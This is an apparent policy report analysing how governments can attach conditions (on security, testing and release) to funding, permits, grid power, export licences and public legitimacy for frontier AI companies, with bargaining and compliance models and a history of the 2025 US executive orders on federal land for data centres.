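# How governments can use money, power supply, cooperation and public standing to steer frontier AI companies

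## What frontier AI companies need from governments

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Private shareholders own these companies and private money pays for most of their work, but at several stages they cannot proceed without a public body's agreement. Planners have to approve a data centre, a utility has to connect it, and an export office may have to license the sale of chips going abroad. A government making one of these decisions can ask for something in return, such as tighter security or a chance to test a model before its public release. In this report, a lever is anything a company needs that a government can grant, delay, refuse or withdraw, and a condition is what the company must do to get or keep it.

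The companies are rich, so it is not obvious that they need governments at all. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the data centre capacity that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion at the start of July.

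Electricity is harder for frontier AI companies to get than capital. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) cites Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI alone by 2028, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Anthropic wants more power stations built, so its projection is best read as an order of magnitude. The essay argues that private capital has been enough to pay for progress in AI so far, but is not enough for infrastructure. According to Fitzgerald's figures, Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion in October because capacity it expected from other firms was late, which left it with money it could not yet spend. Construction runs late for many reasons besides permits.

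### From the data centre to the release

To train a model in the United States, an American company, or a developer building on its behalf, first needs a site. City or county planners decide whether a data centre can be built there, and state environmental agencies usually issue the air permits for generators and gas turbines. On federal land, the department that manages the land also decides. In England, a planning application normally goes to the local council, and ministers can take over the most important cases.

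Companies also need a grid connection, meaning the permission and equipment to draw power from the public network. The company applies to a utility, whose engineers study how the new load would affect lines and substations. Someone has to pay for the upgrades, and large sites often wait years. In the United States, state utility commissions approve prices and terms, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees transmission between states, and the Department of Energy can lend money or offer its own land. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator runs the connection queue and Ofgem is the regulator. A company that will not wait can build a power plant beside the data centre, though a gas plant needs permits too. This is the company's outside option, the best it can do without the government's offer.

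Data centres also need chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of the most advanced ones. A company may need an export licence to fill a data centre in a Gulf country, but not one in Texas, so the bureau can influence how much of the company's computing is abroad.

Training, the weeks or months in which chips turn data into a model, needs less government permission than any other stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. During training, companies still want the state mainly to warn them about foreign spies and help them stop thieves from copying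 the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Government testers may examine a model before its release, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department or at Britain's AI Security Institute. An executive order of June 2026 gives American labs a voluntary 30-day process for handing over models early.

AI companies used to decide for themselves whether to release a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's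 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT 5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).

Once a model is released, some governments also become customers. Defence departments in particular set their own terms when they buy, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over what those terms should be.

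No single office controls this path. A county board can block a building but has no say over what runs inside it. The Commerce Department comes closest to a general gatekeeper because it has a role in chips, testing and, since June, release. Private firms also hold some control. According to press accounts summarised in The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become regulators of a sort, because the labs train and serve their models on the providers' machines.

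### The four levers

Sorted by what the company gets, these needs make four levers: funding, regulatory cooperation, energy infrastructure and market legitimacy.

Funding covers grants, loans, tax breaks, purchases and government shareholdings. It gives governments more influence over companies that are short of money. Google and Meta have large profits from advertising, while the younger labs depend largely on investors' money. In June, Fortune (2026) described these labs as burning tens of billions of dollars a year, with Anthropic a partial exception because its annualized revenue was close to $47 billion in May and it was heading for its first profitable quarter. The chip maker Intel is the American precedent for attaching ownership to public money. In August 2025 the federal government took 9.9% of the company in an $8.9 billion transaction, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand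 Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that much of the sum was grants the government had already promised to Intel but not yet paid. A company that accepts public money may therefore face additional conditions later.

Regulatory cooperation means that agencies explain what they want, decide quickly and ultimately grant approval. It is valuable mostly because it saves time. In the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, estimates that a leading model falls behind rival closed models within a quarter. If so, a delay of a few weeks at release uses up a substantial part of the period in which the model is worth most.

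Energy infrastructure means generating capacity, power lines, substations and the land around them. Governments can speed up one site and leave another in the queue. jhallard imagines officials pressing grid operators and chip suppliers to favour the more cooperative lab, and notes that redirecting chip orders takes months or years, while a working data centre could pass to a new user in weeks. This is a thought experiment about seizure, which goes well beyond anything Washington has done to a lab, but the difference in timing also applies to milder measures.

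Market legitimacy is the willingness of customers, investors, residents and officials to accept a company. A bank will build its software on a model only if it expects the model to stay lawful and available. Investors buy shares expecting that no official will wreck the business. A council needs residents who will tolerate the data centre, and a department needs officials willing to run the model on government computers. A government can help with all four, sometimes at little cost. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, called a federal stake in OpenAI a signal to the market that Washington supported the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors would infer that government contracts were coming, and a stock market listing would look safer.

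Official hostility should have the opposite effect. In jhallard's scenario, a public fight with the government makes investors price in political risk, so the lab's valuation falls and it struggles to raise money and pay for computing it has already ordered. This has not happened in the one real case so far. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, a finding that can shut a supplier out of government work, and the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline in June. Fortune's figure of roughly $1 trillion dates from just after both actions. Investors may have judged that the disputes would pass, or that demand for the models mattered more.

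### How firmly a condition binds

The same request can reach a company in forms that differ a great deal in force. Four degrees cover most of the cases.

| Degree | What the company has done or must do | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Announced a commitment, for example to let federal testers see its models before release | Criticism and lost trust, but no legal penalty of the promise's own |
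| Contract term or condition on a benefit | Accepted terms in exchange for land, money, power or government business | Loss of the benefit, and sometimes repayment or damages |
| Licence | Obtained permission before acting, for example before exporting advanced chips | The act is illegal without the licence, and the agency can refuse or suspend it |
| Statute with penalties | Obeyed a law, such as California's on frontier AI, whether or not it wants anything from the state | Fines or court orders |

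A dispute can move between these degrees quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under a licence requirement from 12 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the requirement, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, to alert officials to malicious activity and to contribute to standards for later models. This arrangement is something between a promise and a condition, and it probably binds Anthropic mainly because the department can bring the controls back. Other companies had reason to take note, even though the order never applied to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether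 they needed internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

### Between regulation and ownership

Ordinary regulation, written by a legislature or agency, applies to every company in a class, and a company cannot escape it by turning down a subsidy. A lever works through an exchange, so it affects only companies that want what the government has. Its terms can differ between companies, and a company with a good enough alternative can refuse them. The two overlap in licensing, where a statute creates the power to license and an official decides how to use it.

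State ownership ranges from a shareholding, which gives a government shareholder rights, to full nationalization, which gives it the whole company. A small stake is best treated as a form of funding, since it brings money and goodwill with limited control. OpenAI has suggested that leading American labs each put 5% of their equity into a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress. NBC Palm Springs valued OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the summer of 2026 would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the industry, from AI developers to chip makers.

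In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis forecast that the US government would mostly gain control over AI labs gradually, through many partial measures, without taking them over. It called this process soft nationalization. Private American companies lead the field, and the group expected the government to want more control as models improve, because advanced AI will matter for military and economic power and the United States has long treated technological superiority as a security priority. The group considered an outright takeover unlikely because officials would fear losing the lead that private competition had produced, because labs such as Google's are closely integrated into companies worth more than $1 trillion, and because smaller measures would meet most security needs. It listed thirteen types of measures, ranging from reporting duties and limits on customers to government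 seats on the board and, at the extreme, a full buyout.

Events since have broadly matched the forecast. The government has pressed for early access to models. For eighteen days in June it decided who could use two models, much like the customer limits on the list. It holds shares in 40 companies by Klaassen's count of November 2026, but public stakes in the leading labs are still only proposals. The Cairo Review concluded in June that soft nationalization was "already underway" and predicted that it would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

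The path has been less steady than the forecast implied. The reporting duties of 2023 lapsed with Biden's order, the June 2026 order on testing contains no licensing requirement, and a looser deal replaced the export controls on Anthropic's models. The idea is also so broad that it is hard to refute, since almost any government action toward a lab fits one of thirteen families. Tech Policy Press goes further and counts subsidies and export controls as the start of nationalization proper, which would include many industries nobody considers nationalized. The forecast's narrower claim that Washington would use partial controls before ownership could have proved false, but it has held so far.

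Critics of the forecast objected early on that its case against a full takeover assumed a government only moderately worried about AI. They argued that a government that believed it was facing a catastrophe, or a decisive weapon, would find ways around the legal and financial obstacles. Convergence replied that a government could get the control it wanted over security matters without taking ownership. The June dispute fits that reply, since an export order was enough to take two models off the market and make their developer agree to terms. But that dispute concerned one suspected flaw and was far less serious than the emergency the critics had in mind.

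## When a conditional benefit changes a company's choice

Anthropic could not lawfully refuse the Commerce Department's directive in June 2026. Most conditions come attached to an offer, though, and a company can turn an offer down. Its decision depends on three amounts: the value of the benefit (B), the cost of meeting the condition (C) and the value of its outside option (O). It accepts if

B − C > O

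Suppose an early grid connection is worth $900 million to a developer, and officials ask in return for security measures that cost $300 million. If the developer's next best plan is worth $500 million, it gains $100 million by accepting. If a supplier then offers the developer gas turbines that raise the value of its next best plan to $700 million, it will refuse, even though the government's offer hasn't changed. The most the government can ask for is the value of the connection minus the value of the next best plan, which falls from $400 million to $200 million. A government's influence therefore depends on how much better the benefit it offers is than the alternative, so it may have little influence over a company that badly needs electricity but can get it elsewhere.

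On-site power, the alternative to the grid, has improved quickly. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power plants at AI data centres, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect only about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity to run on such plants by the end of the year. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast that on-site generation would power more than half of the data centre capacity added each year by 2028. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market and has long been optimistic about on-site power.

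The air permit for such a plant can take a year or more even in the fastest states, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but a developer can often choose which state to apply to. xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and put the power plant on the other side, so the air permit was Mississippi's decision. Mississippi let the turbines run without a permit for up to 12 months as temporary units, which opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026, its Permit Board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. A strict condition from the county around Memphis would have had little effect on xAI, because the company could put the plant in Mississippi instead.

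### What six months are worth

How much a company will accept in return for faster approval depends on how much a delay would cost it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published figures in early 2025 that allow a rough estimate of that cost. The figures accompany its proposal for Special Compute Zones, where developers would get faster permits and help financing power plants in return for stronger security.

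IFP put the capital cost of a data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per GPU, the processor that does most of the work in AI. Over four years this comes to $11,250 a year. Electricity adds about 5% of that, or $552 a year by IFP's more exact calculation. Assume that a gigawatt supports 700,000 GPUs. This allows about 1,430 watts for each GPU and its share of the servers, networking and cooling, while the GPU alone draws 700 watts at its peak. Six idle months then cost

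700,000 × $11,250 × ½ ≈ $3.9 billion

and a year's electricity costs

700,000 × $552 ≈ $0.39 billion.

On these numbers, a six-month delay costs the company as much as ten years of electricity, so it gains about as much if the government gets the site open 18 days earlier as it would from a year of free power.

These figures are illustrative and based on old chips. They also understate the electricity bill, because IFP counted only the GPU's own consumption and an overhead. At IFP's assumed price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and 80% use, a full gigawatt would cost about $0.63 billion a year, so six idle months would cost about as much as six years of power.

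Newer hardware gives a similar cost of delay. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, using Nvidia's GB200 systems, costs $8.5 billion a year in total. Its assumptions on price and use imply that electricity makes up about $0.59 billion of this, and hardware and buildings make up most of the rest. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* covers Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin. It reports that Young Liu, chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn, expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year and depreciation to cost six times as much.

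| Hardware and source | Yearly cost other than electricity, per gigawatt | Six idle months | A year's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, from IFP's figures | $7.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.39 billion |
| GB200, from Epoch AI's model | $7.9 billion | $4.0 billion | $0.59 billion |
| Vera Rubin, from Liu's figures in Mujtaba | $7.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.3 billion |

The close agreement in the third column is partly luck, because the three calculations treat financing and the life of the equipment differently. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, so six idle months could cost from $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion. Although electricity has become a larger share of the total, a 20% discount on the Vera Rubin power bill saves the company only as much as opening 12 days earlier.

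These sums apply only if the company has already bought the chips and cannot use them elsewhere. A company that learns of a delay early can postpone its order or send the chips to another site, and lose much less. The sums also leave out the sales a company misses while it waits. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimated that an AI cloud earned $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, or $5–6 billion in six months. By August 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that large blocks of computing available soon were renting for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion by selling a gigawatt's output to customers. The $100 billion figure looks high beside Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $47 billion in May, and much of a lab's computing goes to research and training, which bring in no immediate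 sales. Lost revenue and idle capital are two ways of measuring the same loss, so adding them together would count it twice.

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a private power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt. At SemiAnalysis's prices, that is roughly 20 days of revenue, so the cost hardly matters. Pandey and colleagues found that companies bought on-site power because they could have it sooner, even though it was often much more expensive than grid power. This suggests that a government can ask for little in return for cheap electricity but a lot in return for cutting months from a company's schedule.

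Faster government approval helps, however, only if the approval is what is holding the project up. Pandey and colleagues reported waits of 18 to 36 months for one common type of gas turbine. If a developer's turbines will not arrive for two years, getting a permit six months early will not speed up the project.

### Keeping to the terms

Accepting a condition does not guarantee that the company will keep meeting it. Once the company has the benefit, it saves money by doing less than it promised, and what holds it back is the prospect of losing the benefit. It has a financial reason to comply if

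d × w × L > S

where d is the chance that the government detects a breach, w is the chance that it then really withdraws the benefit, L is what the company would lose, and S is what it saves by cheating. Take a contract that would bring a company another $2 billion in profit and requires security work costing $100 million. If officials have a 50% chance of finding a breach and a 20% chance of cancelling the contract once they do, cheating carries an expected loss of $200 million and the company should comply. If the chance of cancellation is only 5%, the expected loss is $50 million and cheating pays. The contract is just as large in both cases. Companies also comply out of habit, professional pride or fear of bad publicity, so the formula describes the pressure that comes from the benefit alone.

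A construction permit does badly on this test. Losing it before building starts could cost the developer billions of dollars, but once the site is running, L is close to zero, and the government needs some other way to enforce any promise the developer made to get the permit. A renewable benefit can be withheld later. A customer agency can decline to extend a contract each time it expires, and an export office can refuse the next shipment of chips, although it has much less control over chips that have already arrived. L then equals the value of all the business the company still hopes to do, and it can grow as the company hires staff and builds equipment around the arrangement.

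Officials can get some of the same influence from a one-off approval by granting it in stages or attaching lasting terms. Holbrook and colleagues describe an example from US air permits, in which plants avoid a long federal review by accepting an enforceable cap on their operating hours or fuel. If the owner later wants to change the cap, the plant must go through the full review as if it were new, so the cap limits it for years after construction. IFP suggested paying out federal energy loans in stages, as projects reach milestones, to share risk with developers. Staged payments would also leave the lender with money it could withhold.

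A developer that needs a benefit renewed every year has to consider that officials may ask for more once it has spent billions of dollars on the site. It will therefore value the benefit less or insist on a long fixed term. A 20-year guarantee makes the offer more attractive, but the government gives up most of its later influence. I expect the best terms to fall between the two, such as a long contract that the government can end only for specified breaches.

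The chance of withdrawal, w, depends partly on how much withdrawal would hurt the government. Closing a gigawatt data centre would deprive a county of tax revenue and leave a utility with expensive power lines and no customer for them. A defence department that cancels a contract may lose the model its staff rely on. The company knows this and will take the threat less seriously. Officials may still act to show other companies that they carry out their threats, and this will be easier if a rival can supply the same service.

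For the same reason, a smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one. If a company sees only a 2% chance that officials will carry out a $2 billion cancellation, its expected loss is $40 million. If it sees a 50% chance that they will impose a $200 million penalty, its expected loss is $100 million. Companies are therefore often more likely to believe a threat to suspend one part of a contract or delay the next approval than a threat to end the relationship. The export controls on Anthropic's models were a severe measure, and they lasted only eighteen days.

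### One company or every rival

The cost of a condition also depends on who else has to meet it. Suppose a security programme costs a lab $300 million and delays its next model by six weeks. jhallard estimates that a leading model has only about three months before rivals overtake it, so if rivals face no such delay, the lab may also lose $700 million of business. It would then need a benefit worth $1 billion more than its outside option. If every rival accepts the same programme, no lab gains a lead from the delay and most of the $700 million loss disappears. A benefit worth a little over $300 million more than the outside option may then be enough.

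IFP gives a similar explanation for weak security at American AI companies. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind its competitors, so they all spend too little. The think tank wants the government to offer faster access to energy in return for security, so that companies that protect their models also get their computing sooner.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) formalizes the argument for common rules with a model of two companies. One builds a general AI system, the other adapts it for a particular use, and each decides how much to invest in safety. In some cases, a minimum standard for both companies makes the final product safer and raises each company's payoff. Without the standard, they cannot reach that outcome because neither can commit itself to the necessary investment. The standard serves as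 a commitment device, and the companies would be willing to pay up to their combined gain to have it.

In the same model, under some ways of sharing the profits, a standard set too low leads the developer of the general system to cut its own investment. The final product then meets the minimum but is less safe than it would have been with no rule. The two companies in the model are business partners who share revenue, so the result applies only loosely to labs that compete with each other.

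A conditional benefit also binds only the companies that want it, whereas a law can reach every rival. If four labs accept a security condition that delays their work in exchange for power, and a fifth generates its own, the four still face a competitor without the delay. The condition seemed a small burden when every lab was expected to share it, but it now puts the four at a disadvantage, and some of them may leave too. Foreign labs are outside the arrangement from the start.

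### The threat of a law

A government can also offer a company a chance to avoid a stricter law. Officials propose a voluntary arrangement, and both sides know that the law may follow if they fail to agree. This threat can produce a deal even when the government has no money, land or electricity to give.

The standard model comes from the economics of pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied a regulator that bargains with a polluter while a legislature might impose mandatory controls. Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million and has a 20% chance of passing. Without a deal, the company faces an expected cost of

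20% × $500 million = $100 million

so it gains by accepting any voluntary deal that costs less than $100 million and removes the threat. If the chance of a law rises to 40%, the limit rises to $200 million.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), the working-paper version of their 1998 paper, showed that a deal that benefits both sides always exists when only one company is involved. It also found that the deal is generally stricter when a law is more likely, and that a sufficiently likely law can lead to the best level of pollution control for society, but may not. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a literature review, cites several scholars who likewise expect voluntary programmes to work best under a strong threat.

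*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) explains that a regulator may settle rather than hold out for a law because a deal is certain and saves the effort of getting the law passed. Suppose a law would require ten units of safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so that ten units cost $500 million and two units cost $20 million. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, the regulator can expect two units on average without a deal, so it should accept any deal for more than two. The company's expected cost without a deal is 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, so it will agree to at most the 4.5 or so units that this amount would buy. Any deal between 2 and 4.5 units leaves both better off than waiting to see whether the law passes, and where they settle within that range depends on who bargains better.

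The $100 million limit assumes, as Segerson and Miceli did, that the chance of a law is fixed. That assumption often fails for AI, because companies lobby against bills and can weaken the case for a law by acting early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator puts less effort into legislation when it has less to gain, so a company that has already improved its conduct a little makes a law less likely. Suppose an AI company publishes a safety policy that costs it $10 million, and this cuts the chance of a law from 20% to 10%. The most it would then pay for a deal falls from $100 million to roughly $50 million. Fleckinger and Glachant found that such early action makes society worse off when a voluntary deal follows, but better off when the regulator can use only mandatory rules.

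The simple calculation also assumes that the company keeps its side of the deal. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, pointed out that almost no voluntary agreements with polluters were legally binding, so a regulator could punish a breach only by seeking the law afterwards. The company therefore compares the cost of complying today with a later punishment, to which it gives less weight. If it values a dollar of next year's costs at 80 cents today, the most expensive deal it will keep in the example falls from $100 million to $80 million. It may even sign a deal it doesn't intend to keep, just to delay the law. That temptation is probably stronger in AI than in most polluting industries, because a lab that delays a law by a year may release several models in the meantime.

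In one way, though, lobbying works in the regulator's favour, because a company that accepts a deal saves the money it would have spent fighting the bill. If our company would have spent $30 million on the fight, it should be willing to pay up to $130 million for a deal. In Glachant's model, when companies always keep their agreements, this saving is large enough to make the voluntary deal better for society than the law a lobbied legislature would pass. If companies may break their agreements, either the deal or the law can be better.

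A deal is also worth less if it removes only part of the threat. The model has one legislature, which doesn't legislate if the regulator and the company agree, but an American AI company faces Congress and fifty state legislatures. If a law would cost the company $500 million, and a deal with federal officials cuts the total chance of one only from 20% to 12% because states may still legislate, the deal is worth just $40 million to the company. A law would also bind all of the company's rivals, while a voluntary deal might bind the company alone and cause it to lose customers, so it could prefer the law.

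With several companies, each would like the others to satisfy the government. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through a case with two identical polluters, who together emit 20 units. The regulator wants 16, and it will impose a tax of $4 on every unit emitted if they do not get there voluntarily. Each company's profit depends on what both of them do:

| | Second company joins | Second company stays out |
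|---|---|---|
| First company joins | $96 each | First $84, second $100 |
| First company stays out | First $100, second $84 | $64 each |

If one company joins, the other does better by staying out and earning $100. If one stays out, the other does better by joining and earning $84 instead of the $64 it would keep after paying the tax. So one company makes the whole reduction and the other makes none. The regulator still meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if the two had shared the reduction.

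This reassuring part of the result does not carry over well to AI. One factory can cut its pollution further to make up for another, but a careful lab cannot make a rival's untested model safe by testing its own models twice as hard. When the danger comes from the least careful company, a voluntary scheme needs nearly everyone to join, and any company that might refuse has a strong bargaining position. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds something similar in negotiations between a regulator and several polluters, where the company that takes the hardest line on environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

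## Federal land and permits in exchange for security

For six months in 2025, US policy was to lease federal land for AI data centres on condition that developers protected their models against theft. President Biden set the terms in an executive order days before he left office, and President Trump revoked it in July. The Energy Department has continued to offer its land to developers, but the terms it has announced mostly concern electricity.

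### What each side gives

The government can start the exchange by offering a developer a site on federal land. On private land, a developer usually needs zoning approval from state or local officials, a multi-year process that Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) describes as among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. A developer on federal land can skip that process, but its project needs a federal review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). That review can also take years, so a lease alone may not save time.

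Officials can shorten the review by studying the general effects of data centres once, in a programmatic review, and reusing the results at each site. They can also create a categorical exclusion, which exempts a class of projects with little environmental effect from detailed study. IFP found that exclusions had cut reviews from months or years to weeks, and that more than 99.5% of federal highway projects used them in the 2022 fiscal year. Laws such as the Clean Water Act still apply to excluded projects.

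The government can also help finance the power plant. A gas turbine may take up to 20 years to pay for itself, but AI chips last only about four, so investors cannot be sure that the data centre will need the plant's electricity for long enough. New technologies are even harder to finance. IFP gives the example of NuScale, a developer of small nuclear reactors, whose deal with a group of utilities in Utah collapsed after it raised its price by half because of rising costs. A federal loan or guarantee moves some of this risk from investors to taxpayers.

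In return, the developer spends money on security. It might screen staff for foreign ties, guard chips on their way to the site, restrict who can copy the model's weights and let government hackers test its defences. It agrees to these duties in the lease or loan contract, before it receives the land or money, and officials later check that it fulfils them.

### The argument for Special Compute Zones

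IFP argues for this exchange on the grounds that a lab that counts only its own losses from a theft will spend too little on security, and that the race with other labs makes this worse. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but a thief can run a stolen copy for relatively little. The lab would lose business, and the public would be exposed to whatever a hostile government did with the model.

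Labs also lack the expertise to stop the best state-backed hackers without help from intelligence agencies. IFP cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting models from such attackers would take far more investment than labs were on course to make.

IFP proposed offering labs faster access to power in exchange for better security, though Congress could also order them to spend more on security. IFP considered faster access to power the most valuable thing the government could offer them. Each Special Compute Zone would hold a cluster of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest in early 2025, and the zones together would eventually supply tens or hundreds of gigawatts. A training cluster does not have to be near its users, so the government could put the zones wherever power plants were quickest to build, such as on federal land,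 beside existing nuclear plants or at coal plants about to close.

If six idle months cost about $3.9 billion per gigawatt, opening a 5-gigawatt site six months early would be worth almost $20 billion to a developer whose chips were ready. IFP did not estimate the cost of its security programme, but an incentive of that size could pay for an expensive one.

IFP wanted to use the Defense Production Act to speed up these projects. One part of the Act lets the president move chosen orders to the front of a supplier's queue, which could help a developer waiting for gas turbines. Another part allows loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and IFP argued this wording might let agencies skip NEPA reviews. It acknowledged that projects under the Act had always gone through these reviews before.

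Attaching security terms to federal support was less new. Chip makers that took subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in China, and the Commerce Department could take the money back if they did. The government had also required cybersecurity plans from companies that received 2009 grants to modernise the power grid.

### The ten lease conditions of January 2025

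President Biden ordered a similar exchange before IFP published its proposal. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three suitable sites by the end of February 2025 and choose developers by the end of June. It also listed ten terms for the leases.

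| Subject | What the lease had to include |
|---|---|
| Timetable | A target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027 |
| Clean power | Enough new clean generation to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour |
| Costs | Payment by the developer of all costs, including environmental reviews, power lines, eventual removal of the buildings and a market rent |
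| Security | Standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering model weights as well as buildings and equipment |
| Model evaluation | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations of the models' risks |
| Investors | Disclosure of who was financing the site and the models, and limits on anyone the departments considered a security risk |
| Government use | Regular national-security assessments of the models, and government access to them at market rates or better |
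| Small companies | A plan to offer spare computing to startups and other small firms |
| Other clean energy | A look at options such as geothermal power, long-duration storage and carbon capture |
| Chips | A share of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to start using them |

The departments had to include these terms only as far as the law allowed and they judged consistent with the national interest. The order also gave the Defense Department a year to write stricter rules for protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. It required the Energy Department to impose much the same rules where it had the authority.

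The evaluation term covered even models that a company only ran or stored at the site, so the company could not avoid it by training elsewhere. But the term set no standard that a model had to meet, and it gave the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, no power to delay a release.

IFP criticised the order for opening federal land without a full plan to speed up permits, for setting security requirements that were too weak, and for insisting on clean power when gas would have to supply much of the electricity in the near term. The permitting and clean-power faults also made strong security harder to require. A lease that saved little time was worth less to a developer, and the clean-power rule used up part of what the developer would spend to get it, which left less for costly security.

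### What the July order kept

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Trump administration, 2025), issued as Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025, revoked the January order in a single sentence. The fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025) justified this on the grounds that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The clean-power terms could be called climate requirements, but the revocation also removed the terms on model security and evaluation, which concerned neither DEI nor climate.

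The new order contains none of the ten conditions. It mentions national security mostly as a reason to help a project, since protecting national security is one of the ways a large data centre, or a project that supplies one, can qualify for support. Agencies offering finance must do so in a way consistent with national security, and the Defense Department must consider the security of its bases when it leases land on them. The order does not stop an agency from writing any of the old conditions into a lease, but the agency would have to choose to do so and negotiate them with the developer.

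But the benefits grew. A data centre now qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A power line or component factory that serves data centres also qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Commerce Department was to start offering financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost will normally no longer trigger a NEPA review.

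The Trump administration also told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on both private and federal land. This made it easier for developers to build without federal land, so a later administration that wanted to restore the security terms would have less bargaining power.

### What happened at the Energy Department's sites

According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), the Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then chose four to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked for proposals at the last three between September and November 2025. The January order was no longer in force by then, so bidders did not have to consider its conditions.

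The largest project is at a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. In March 2026, SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, announced plans for a 10-gigawatt campus there with more than 9 gigawatts of gas-fired power. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of the campus's capacity for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). SB Energy will build, own and run the data centres. OpenAI said that SB Energy would pay the full cost of grid upgrades and new power lines, and that OpenAI would put $40 million into a community fund and publish a yearly report on hiring, water and energy.

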